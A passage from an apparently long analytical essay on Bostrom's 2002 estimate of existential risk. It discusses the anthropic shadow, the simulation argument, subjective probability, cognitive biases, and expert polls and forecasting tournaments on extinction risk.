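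For some of these disasters, other planets provide more reliable evidence. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole. The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. We could never observe it elsewhere and survive, because it would reach us at the same moment as its light.

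Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction was likely to have reached them. Our planet's late formation makes a high rate implausible. They ruled out an average interval shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion years at 99% and 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

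This also limits the danger from accelerators, provided that nature produces equivalent collisions. If natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion a year. By the time the original flaw was corrected, a large American collider had been running for five years relying on a safety report that contained it, according to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg.

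*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a broader estimate, an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would give humans only about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so that rate is almost certainly too high. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would give them one chance in ten.

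| Record of survival | Confidence in the limit | Yearly risk is below | Risk per century is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Almost certain | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Modest | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Modest | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower.

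Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether selection could have biased their results. Humans may have needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case only species with a long past can study their own survival. They tested four versions of this idea. In the first, a single chance event produces the ability to make scientific observations. Even if that event would normally take billions of years to occur, the limits change by less than a factor of two.

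If extinction usually came quickly, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it quickly too. With a typical survival time of 1,000 years, such a species would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000. Two other versions of the model, one in which the chance of developing science grows over time and one in which developing it takes several steps, usually give a similar result.

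The bias becomes severe only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case, every species takes the same fixed time to develop science, and if that time were nearly 200,000 years, our record of survival would give no useful information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

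They also compared their limits with evidence that depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago is a harder case, since Ćirković and colleagues thought it might have left only about 1,000 people alive. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. This makes it less likely that humans survived only by great luck.

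### Thomas's objection to the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. *Anthropic Bias* opens with a net that can catch only large fish, so a catch of large fish is no evidence about small ones. Thomas supposes instead that the angler knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of its holes is then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. The relevant question is what her evidence supports, not whether she could have had different evidence.

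The same applies to volcanoes. Suppose the survivors on a planet know of one eruption in eleven million years and are comparing a true rate of 50% per million years with a rate of 1 in 11. As before, they have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. If they take their survival for granted, a single eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But out of 1,000 planets, about 390 would still have inhabitants after eleven million years at the lower rate, compared with one or two at the higher rate. When the survivors count both the single eruption and their own survival, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio they would get by ignoring the anthropic shadow.

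Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could use the Earth's long history as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know all the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's opinion about volcanoes.

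If Thomas is right, the limits on natural risk need no correction for selection. The limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated would hold even if science required a fixed waiting time. Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% limit on vacuum decay would strengthen from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

Much depends on how we describe the evidence. Thomas treats it as the survival of this particular planet, which is unlikely if disasters are common. Bostrom argues in *Anthropic Bias* that we should not single out this planet when we ask why intelligent life evolved here. In a large enough universe, somebody would have a long record of survival whatever the rate of disasters. The self-indication assumption would support Thomas's result, since more observers survive when disasters are rare, but he relies instead on the principle that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances. He expects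 some readers to dispute how he applies it. Still, his example of Jill is hard to answer, and a reader can reject part of his theory and still see that leaving survival out of the calculation can be badly misleading.

### What past survival leaves open

For natural extinction, the dispute makes little practical difference. A yearly risk of 1 in 350 would add up to 25% over a century, but that is 40 times the loosest limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give. At that limit, natural causes would take about 4,000 years to produce a 25% risk of extinction, and at 1 in 870,000 a year they would take about 250,000 years. Because Bostrom set no deadline, natural disasters could eventually account for much of his 25%, but not in the next few centuries.

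The limits apply only to extinction. A natural disaster that permanently ended industrial civilisation would be what Bostrom calls a crunch, and the survival of Stone Age hunters is poor evidence about whether modern societies would recover. Some natural dangers, such as disease, may also have grown. But for natural disease to now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

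By 2013, Bostrom was more willing to use the record of survival than he had been in 2002. He wrote that natural causes were unlikely to destroy humanity within the next hundred years, because humanity had survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He added that this record was no reason for confidence about dangers humanity had never faced.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit the evidence is thin. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement.

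When Bostrom published his paper, humanity had survived 57 years with nuclear weapons. The method that puts the yearly risk from natural causes below 1 in 87,000 can, with so short a record, rule out only a yearly risk above about 4%. If human-made dangers carried a steady 25% risk per century, people would have had an 85% chance of getting through those 57 years. With a 1% risk per century, the chance would have been about 99%. Survival was likely either way, so it hardly helps to choose between the two figures. There is also no survival record for technologies that nobody has built yet.

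## The simulation argument as a reason for pessimism

Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument but accepted another argument about observers, the simulation argument. It concerns computer simulations so detailed that the people in them are conscious. If civilisations like ours eventually run enough of these simulations, most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should expect to be among them. Bostrom concluded that anyone who denies living in a simulation must give up many hopeful views of the future.

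Bostrom found the argument while he was a lecturer at Yale. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) recalls trying a rough version on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences. They would call it "kind of interesting" and change the subject. He thought of the rigorous form one evening on the way to the gym. The first draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), dates from May 2001, and *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the final version in 2003.

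Bostrom uses "ancestor simulation" to mean a simulation that a posthuman civilisation runs of its own history, with conscious people in it. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

### The share of people who are simulated

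Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each simulation replays a whole history, so it also contains *H* people. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then:

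*f* = *pNH* ÷ (*pNH* + *H*) = *pN* ÷ (*pN* + 1)

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become posthuman and only 1% of those are interested in ancestor simulations, but that each of these runs a million. The average *N* is then 10,000, *pN* is 100, and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or 99%. Simulated people would be in the minority only if fewer than one in a million civilisations at our stage went on to run simulations on this scale.

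A posthuman civilisation could run a million ancestor simulations with very little of its computing power. In the 2001 draft, Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴². He then calculates how many operations it would take to simulate the minds of 100 billion people who lived for 50 years each. His total is over a hundred times too low, partly because he counted 3 million seconds in a year instead of about 31 million. With the correct total, one such computer would still need at most 16 millionths of a second to simulate all of human history, or 16 seconds to do so a million times.

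The last step converts the fraction into a personal probability. If 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing in your experience indicates which group you belong to, you should be 99% sure that you are simulated. Bostrom calls this the bland indifference principle.

The formula contains a mistake that nobody reported for years. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out that *H* cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many people in their histories as civilisations that don't. For example, 99 civilisations might become posthuman and run 1,000 ancestor simulations each, while one never becomes posthuman but lasts so long that ten million times as many people live in it as in any of the others. About 99% of all people would then be unsimulated even though almost every civilisation became posthuman and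 ran simulations, so all three statements would be false.

Bostrom and Kulczycki repair the argument by assuming that such differences are not astronomically large, and show that a limit of a million to one is enough. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before doing so, a civilisation would have to keep a population of 20 billion for some 100 million years, without dying out or becoming posthuman, to exceed that limit. This makes the assumption easy to accept. Wehr (2017) found and corrected further errors in the repaired versions, but considers the results much less impressive than they first appeared.

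### Why Bostrom called the conclusion pessimistic

Most people think they are not simulated, so they have to accept the first statement or the second. If the first is true, we will almost certainly fail to become posthuman, unless we have some reason to think our civilisation is safer than others at its stage. Bostrom saw no such reason. In the draft, he thought the most natural cause of this failure would be extinction through some powerful and dangerous technology. But the first statement would also be true if civilisation stayed near its present level until it died out, or if it collapsed and left primitive societies behind. All these outcomes are bangs or crunches by his 2002 definitions, and therefore existential disasters.

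The second statement covers a wider range of futures. Posthumans might ban ancestor simulations because of the suffering in them, which would not be a disaster. They might also find our history scientifically worthless, or prefer to get pleasure from direct brain stimulation. Since a few enthusiasts could run a huge number of simulations, the ban or the loss of interest would have to be nearly universal. Bostrom inferred that these posthuman societies would not contain wealthy individuals who had human-like desires and were free to act on them. Some of these societies might count as shrieks or whimpers.

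In 2002 Bostrom called the simulation argument's conclusion "a pessimistic one" because it narrows the range of good futures we can reasonably believe in. This is a weaker claim than saying that disaster is likely. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes the argument as a source of "coherence constraints", or limits on which beliefs about the future are consistent with each other.

Suppose that before hearing the argument, a woman gives a 10% probability to almost every civilisation failing to reach posthumanity, 40% to some reaching it but almost none of those running simulations, and 50% to enough of them running simulations that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. If she is certain that she is not simulated, she has to drop the third possibility, and the probability of near-universal failure doubles to 20%. If she accepts that she may be simulated, she can keep all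 three figures. The argument makes her more pessimistic about reaching posthumanity only to the extent that she refuses to believe she is simulated.

### The risk of a shutdown

If we are simulated, we face an additional danger, because whoever runs the simulation could stop it. Bostrom knew that some readers would find it frivolous to list this hazard next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave it out unless somebody refuted the simulation argument.

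The 2001 draft suggests that simulators might stop a simulation just before its civilisation became posthuman, because they would then have to supply the vast computing power it would use. Bostrom writes that we may hope we are simulated, since that makes it less likely that humanity will go extinct before becoming posthuman. But if simulators usually stop simulations that early, he writes, our best hope is that almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like us.

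Bostrom is less pessimistic about computing demands in the 2025 FAQ. The simulators could limit how much computing their simulated civilisations use, or end a civilisation without necessarily ending the individuals in it. He also discusses a danger that the philosopher Preston Greene described in 2020. If the simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop, an experiment that proved to us that we were simulated would spoil their study and give them a reason to end the simulation. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run such an experiment, though he doubts that anyone could design one. He considers philosophical arguments safe, because unsimulated people would reason in the same way.

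Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, uses Greene's work to defend the second statement. Greene had also warned that running ancestor simulations might get our own simulation shut down, because simulations within simulations need extra computing power. Harris argues that advanced civilisations would avoid this risk by not running ancestor simulations. That would be good news, since we could then be unsimulated and still have a long future. In his annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom replies that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilisations took the risk, or if a few of their members did so against the general interest.

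The probability of a fatal shutdown is the probability that we are simulated multiplied by the probability that, if so, someone will stop the simulation before we become posthuman. Harris reports that in 2005 Bostrom put the first probability at about 20%. If the second were 50%, shutdown would add ten percentage points to the total risk, but if it were 5%, shutdown would add only one. Nobody has evidence about how simulators behave, so shutdown could account for much of Bostrom's 25% or almost none of it.

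### Objections to the argument

The indifference principle has attracted the most philosophical criticism. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) thinks that conscious simulated people will probably outnumber humans one day, but denies that he should therefore believe he is one of them. If he is right, we can expect a long future full of simulations and still be confident that we are human, and this reason for pessimism disappears.

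Weatherson's main example is a woman who knows that 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while listening to a bootleg recording, watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is almost certain that no other human has had quite that experience. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. Nearly all simulated people are sumans and nearly all humans are not, so about 90% of people are sumans. If she relies on proportions alone, she should be about 90% sure that she is simulated and about 90% sure that she is a suman. But because she has had the experience, she can be a suman only if she is human, so she cannot be 90% sure of both.

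The natural response is that "suman" is a contrived category and that she knows something relevant to whether she belongs to it. Weatherson answers that no purely formal rule would exclude "suman" without also excluding "simulated". In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replies that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle. In the FAQ, he defends the principle by arguing that if everyone guessed that they lived before the first simulations, almost everyone would be wrong.

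The example shows that proportions are not always a good guide, but it gives no reason to think she is human. Weatherson's other suggestion may be stronger. Perhaps a person who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who sees a simulated one, even if the experiences feel identical. Philosophers who accept this view of evidence can reject the indifference principle without relying on sumans.

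Bostrom's objection to the doomsday argument does not apply to the simulation argument, because the reference class only needs to include people whose experiences are like ours. He admits in the FAQ that it is less clear whether the indifference principle would apply to simulations of beings very different from us.

The argument also assumes that simulated people would be conscious. If they would not be, each of us can tell from our own consciousness that we are not simulated, and the number of simulations our descendants run would not affect our estimate of the risk. Bostrom assumed that copying a brain's processes in enough detail, for example neuron by neuron, would produce a conscious mind. Chalmers (2024) defends the simulation hypothesis against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that anyone could simulate humanlike brains and questions whether a mind can run on any suitable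 material. Godfrey-Smith (2025) continued the exchange in *Simulation Scenarios*.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to make the dispute more precise. It accepts that some simulations might not be conscious, and requires that the machine itself carry out the relevant computation, so that an outside observer's interpretation isn't enough. On this account, a critic who thinks biology, heat or quantum physics matters has to specify which structure the simulation lacks. This is a fair demand, but if the critic can't meet it, we still don't know whether simulated people would be conscious.

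Another objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. Our estimates of future computing power come from the world we observe, which might be simulated. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch argues that Bostrom has no good reason to trust our evidence about computers while doubting our evidence that we have biological bodies.

In the FAQ, Bostrom argues that at least one of the three statements is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are, the third statement is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original argument applies. The weak point is the second case, because the original argument includes the indifference principle, which requires us to ignore our apparent bodies when we judge whether we are simulated. Birch objects that we have no reason to ignore them.

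The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that the computing required makes it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that such critiques assume a complete simulation of the universe. The simulators would need only enough detail to convince the people inside, and could fill in the rest when someone looked, as some computer games do. They could also edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake.

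### Even credences and the 25%

Bostrom ends the 2001 draft by saying that it seems reasonable, "given our ignorance", to spread our doubt "roughly evenly" over the three statements, and he kept this advice in the 2003 version. An even split gives a third to the first statement, under which existential disaster is almost certain. That alone makes the total risk about 33%, above his 25% minimum. If the risk were also 10% under each of the other two statements, the total would be 40%.

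This calculation would explain both why Bostrom thought a figure below 25% misguided and why he added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. But it is a reconstruction, since the 2002 paper cites the draft without mentioning the even split. Bostrom writes there only that the indirect arguments together "add important constraints" to the evidence about particular technologies.

He has also moved away from an even split. In *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations* (Bostrom, 2009), he says he believes we are probably not simulated, and in the 2025 FAQ he recommends only "some non-negligible probability" for each statement. If the third statement gets 20%, the first two must share at least 80%. Anyone who wants to keep the first below 25% must then give the second more than 55%, and so think it likely that virtually every posthuman civilisation avoids running ancestor simulations.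 This is a bold prediction, though not an absurd one, because nobody has observed a posthuman civilisation.

The even split has little support, because it depends on how we count the possibilities. The draft describes two main ways the second statement could come true, an effective ban and a loss of interest. If we count these separately, there are four possibilities, and the first statement gets 25%. A fifth possibility would lower that to 20%. Bostrom's choice of three comes from the structure of his formula, not from evidence about how often civilisations fail.

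The study of particular hazards gives us some evidence about that, though it is uncertain. Someone who concludes from it that near-universal failure has only a 5% probability need not raise her estimate to 33% because of the simulation argument. She can divide the other 95% between the second and third statements. Even if a quarter of all civilisations at our stage destroyed themselves, the first statement would be false, because three-quarters would survive.

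## How the evidence became a number, and how far such judgments can be trusted

Bostrom did not calculate the figure of 25% from his list of hazards or from any of his abstract arguments. He calls it his "subjective opinion", and in probability theory "subjective" has a more exact meaning than "based on a hunch".

### A risk of something impossible

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a risk requires only some subjective probability of disaster, given what people know at the time, even if the objective probability is zero. In 2013 he made the same point with a cave that might contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you even if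 it is empty.

A subjective probability can change even when only our knowledge has changed. By tracking the large asteroids, astronomers cut the estimated chance of an impact this century by a factor of 24. Bostrom's 25% reflects the evidence available in 2002, and anyone who wants the "best current subjective estimate" today has to make a new one. Later events can't easily prove him wrong, either. If humanity flourishes for a million years, 25% may still have been a sensible figure in 2002, just as a driver who gets home safely without a seat belt may still have taken a foolish risk.

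One common way to measure how strongly people believe something is to see what bets they will accept. If a ticket that pays £1 when an event happens trades at 25p, traders are treating the event as about 25% likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that in other contexts such betting odds could stand in for the best current estimate, though not define it. But "only a fool would bet on human extinction", he writes, since the winner could never collect. Even a trader who thought extinction 90% likely would pay nothing for the ticket, so its price would be close to zero whatever people believed.

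Forecasting websites have since run into this problem. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe a question about human extinction on Metaculus, a site where people make predictions for credits. Metaculus can't award credits to anyone who correctly predicts extinction, so it asks users to answer in good faith. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, recorded that in July 2019 the median answer for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%. Presumably a minority of much higher answers pulled up the mean. Even if Metaculus could reward correct predictions of extinction, it would be unclear whether to treat the median or the mean as the crowd's opinion.

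### How an opinion can call a lower figure misguided

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom explained the relevant probability as something like "the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign" on the available evidence. The probability is subjective because it depends on evidence, but people can still get it wrong. The loosest theory of subjective probability allows any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Under that theory, someone who gives existential disaster 2% and its absence 98% has made no mistake and can't be called misguided. Bostrom can't have had this theory in mind in 2002, because he wrote of the "best" estimate.

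This explanation suggests that a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational degree of belief, a view that philosophers call uniqueness. If uniqueness is true, the evidence available in 2002 supported one correct probability of existential disaster, and in Bostrom's opinion it was at least 25%. Similarly, a doctor might say that, in her opinion, it would be a mistake to put a patient's chance of recovery below 25%. She is giving an opinion, but she thinks other doctors can be wrong about the question.

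Nobody knows how an ideally reasonable observer would turn the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial life, a mousepox experiment and an argument about computer simulations into one number. Permissivism is the rival view that two people can weigh the same evidence differently without either being mistaken. Bostrom's remark about the range of estimates open to responsible thinkers fits this view better.

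If several estimates are reasonable, a minimum becomes harder to defend. Bostrom could put the probability at 35% based only on his own weighing of the evidence, but to call 20% misguided, he has to show that no reasonable weighing gives that figure. He could fault an estimate of 20% from someone who had never heard of superintelligence or had forgotten that permanent stagnation counts as an existential disaster. He gives no reason to reject the same estimate from someone who had read everything he had.

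His best general argument against low figures, which the 2013 paper takes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, is that any calculation of a risk may itself contain a mistake. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. If there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

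This argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the total risk at one in a million. It doesn't help us choose between 10% and 25%, because a possible error of a few percentage points makes little difference to figures that large. It also applies to Bostrom, whose own weighing might contain a flaw. With an estimate as high as 25%, correcting that flaw could easily lower it.

### The missing step

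After presenting the indirect arguments, Bostrom writes that they add to what we can learn from studying particular technologies, "although there is not room here to elaborate on the details". He then appeals to the balance of evidence and gives his figure of at least 25%. He doesn't say what probability the hazards suggested on their own, how much each indirect argument changed it, or whether he combined the evidence using a formula or intuition.

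Suppose a reader's own survey of the hazards gives a total risk of 15%, while spreading belief evenly over the three statements of the simulation argument can give 40%. If she averages the two figures, she arrives at 17.5% when the second gets a tenth of the weight and 27.5% when it gets half. She reaches Bostrom's minimum of 25% only if that weight is at least 40%, and Bostrom gives no advice in the paper about what it should be.

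Beard and colleagues suggest that Bostrom may have started with a prior, a probability held before looking at the specific evidence, which he derived from the abstract arguments and then adjusted. If so, most of the prior must have come from the simulation argument, since he had set the doomsday argument aside and thought the Great Filter gave at most subtle hints. But he could just as well have started with the hazards. The order would make no difference in an exact calculation, but it might affect someone judging by feel, because people tend to stay close to the figure they start with.

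Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior, or starting estimate, may largely decide the result. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because later evidence outweighs it.

Bostrom didn't show how he reached his figure, and the reason he gave was lack of space. The simplest way to show it would have been to put a number on each hazard. Beard and colleagues describe another technique, in which the estimator records only what each piece of evidence contributes. In their illustration, evidence that humans adapt well to new environments might support a 30% probability that we survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that we don't, with the other 60% left uncommitted. A critic who thinks humans are less adaptable can change those two numbers and recalculate. An estimator can also imagine many detailed futures and judge what proportion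 of them end in extinction. According to Beard and colleagues, nobody in the field had yet used any of these techniques well, so Bostrom's omission was normal. They think estimators usually leave out their reasoning to protect their reputations, since a clear chain of reasoning gives other people something to criticize.

Nobody can check how the evidence led to the 25% figure. A critic can argue that molecular nanotechnology should not have been ranked first among the hazards, and may well be right, but can't work out whether the minimum should then fall to 24% or to 10%.

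People sometimes judge well without being able to explain how. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any instrument shows it, and we trust her because she has been right about many earlier patients. No one has such a record with existential disasters, so our trust in an estimate has to rest on the reasons given for it.

### Good stories and confident drivers

The last evidence Bostrom considers before giving his figure comes from psychology. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, we would overrate the futures that make good stories. He calls this error good-story bias. Many films show heroes defeating an invasion of monsters or robots, but very few show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, which Bostrom says "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Yet the second kind of future may be much more probable.

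To correct for good-story bias, we should believe a little more in boring possibilities and a little less in dramatic ones. Bostrom expects this to shift probability from one existential risk to another, and "possibly" to raise the total. It could also lower the total, because some existential risks are themselves dramatic, such as a swarm of self-copying machines that eats the living world or a computer that dismantles the solar system. He cites no experiment that measures the bias, so even readers who accept that it exists don't know how big a correction to make.

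There was more research on optimism, but its findings were mixed. About three-quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver. Almost half of the sociologists in one survey expected to be among the top ten in their field, and 94% in another thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Most people also seemed to think that common misfortunes were less likely to happen to them than to others. If we are similarly optimistic about our species, we will underestimate existential risk.

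Many researchers, however, believed that the public overestimates well-publicized risks, such as plane crashes and murders, and a 1999 poll found people overestimating a wide range of ordinary threats to their own health. A 2001 study concluded that the data were consistent with people estimating risks more or less rationally. Bostrom wonders in a footnote whether the public had learned from the earlier research, in which case psychologists were "shooting after a moving target".

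He also notes that some of the best-known results may not show bias at all. If nine drivers have one accident each and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten really are safer than average. Some of the studies avoided this problem by asking a better question.

Bostrom concludes that the data are "ambiguous", and that even firm evidence about personal risks would be an uncertain guide to existential ones. That seems right, so this research can't have done much to raise or lower his figure.

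Another of Bostrom's footnotes shows how wrong a brilliant and well-informed person can be. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom quotes this to show that insiders took the danger seriously. Von Neumann died in 1957 and the war has not happened, though his prediction has not strictly been refuted because he gave no date.

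### When one person's opinion is good enough

Beard and colleagues class Bostrom's figure as an individual opinion. They examined 66 sources that gave probabilities for existential risks or related disasters, and found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on artificial intelligence did so. Beard and colleagues also compared ten methods of estimating these probabilities and gave each an informal rating, from very low to high, on four criteria.

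| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

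The main weakness of individual opinion is how it handles uncertainty. People are routinely overconfident, and Beard and colleagues think this is especially troublesome when a figure is attached to someone's name. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty, so that the things they call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time. Few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had such training. Published estimates tend to combine a precise number with a vague hedge, such as Bostrom's "may be considerably higher."

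Whether an opinion is good enough also depends on what people want to do with it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish several uses. Someone calculating the costs and benefits of a safety measure needs an accurate probability. A government choosing which of two dangers to tackle first may need to know only which is more likely. For people who want different groups to work together on a problem, even a rough lower limit could be enough if the groups agree on it.

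Bostrom used his 25% minimum mainly to persuade more people to study the subject. In 2002, when there was almost no research to consult, one well-read person's opinion was a reasonable way to start the discussion.

Problems arise when others use the number for purposes that require more precision. Rowe and Beard warn that journalists and policy makers often turn a range or a limit into an exact estimate, sometimes by treating one of the bounds as the prediction. Aird avoided this mistake by listing Bostrom's minimum as "Probably at or above 25%". His spreadsheet also converts estimates into yearly risks, but it shows an error message for this one because Bostrom gave no number of years.

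Beard and colleagues write in their conclusion that a published probability is not worth repeating merely because it exists. They recommend wider use of structured methods, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. These methods take more time and money than asking one philosopher, but a group can draw on more knowledge than any one member has, and some of its members' errors may cancel out.

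### The Oxford poll of 2008

Bostrom helped carry out one of the first attempts to ask a group for such estimates. In July 2008 his institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where participants were asked in an informal questionnaire for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median, or middle, answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

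| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
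| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The median probability for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, they judged a million deaths more likely than not, but extinction about a thousand times less likely.

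Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have been meant as zero. If so, the medians are too high. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention two biases. The availability heuristic leads people to overrate whatever comes easily to mind, and participants at a conference on catastrophes had presumably been hearing mostly about catastrophes. Unpacking bias is the tendency to give something a higher total probability after seeing it broken down into parts, and this questionnaire listed eight causes of mass death.

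The eight extinction medians sum to 17.6%. This is close to 19%, but the match offers little reassurance, because the categories overlap (nuclear wars are also wars) and the medians for separate risks don't generally sum to the median for the total risk. Beard and colleagues similarly warn that multiplying a group's median for the arrival of superintelligence by its median for superintelligence causing extinction if it arrives can give a very different result from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence.

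The report plots each answer as a grey dot but doesn't state how many people took part. The participants weren't a random sample of experts, because they had chosen to attend a conference held by Bostrom's institute. The conference took place six years after his paper appeared, and many of them had probably read it. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent for this sort of reason. Asking many people is better than asking one only if they don't all copy the same source, so the poll supports Bostrom's figure less than it seems to.

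The poll asked only about extinction before 2100, so its median of 19% does not show that the participants were more optimistic than Bostrom either. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied to Beard and colleagues that the probability of catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count, so nobody should give a probability without specifying the severity. A participant with the median view would reach 25% by adding six percentage points for crunches, shrieks, whimpers and any disaster after 2100. The poll is therefore compatible with Bostrom's minimum, which most participants could probably have accepted.

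### The tournament of 2022

A much more careful study took place fourteen years later. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict events, can identify those who are consistently good at it, the best of whom are called superforecasters. But Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters become noticeably less accurate when events are more than a year away. Nor can anyone score a prediction of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that might stand in for the long-term outcome.

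The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, therefore ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the two types of group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could win prize money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

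The results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" in the table means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

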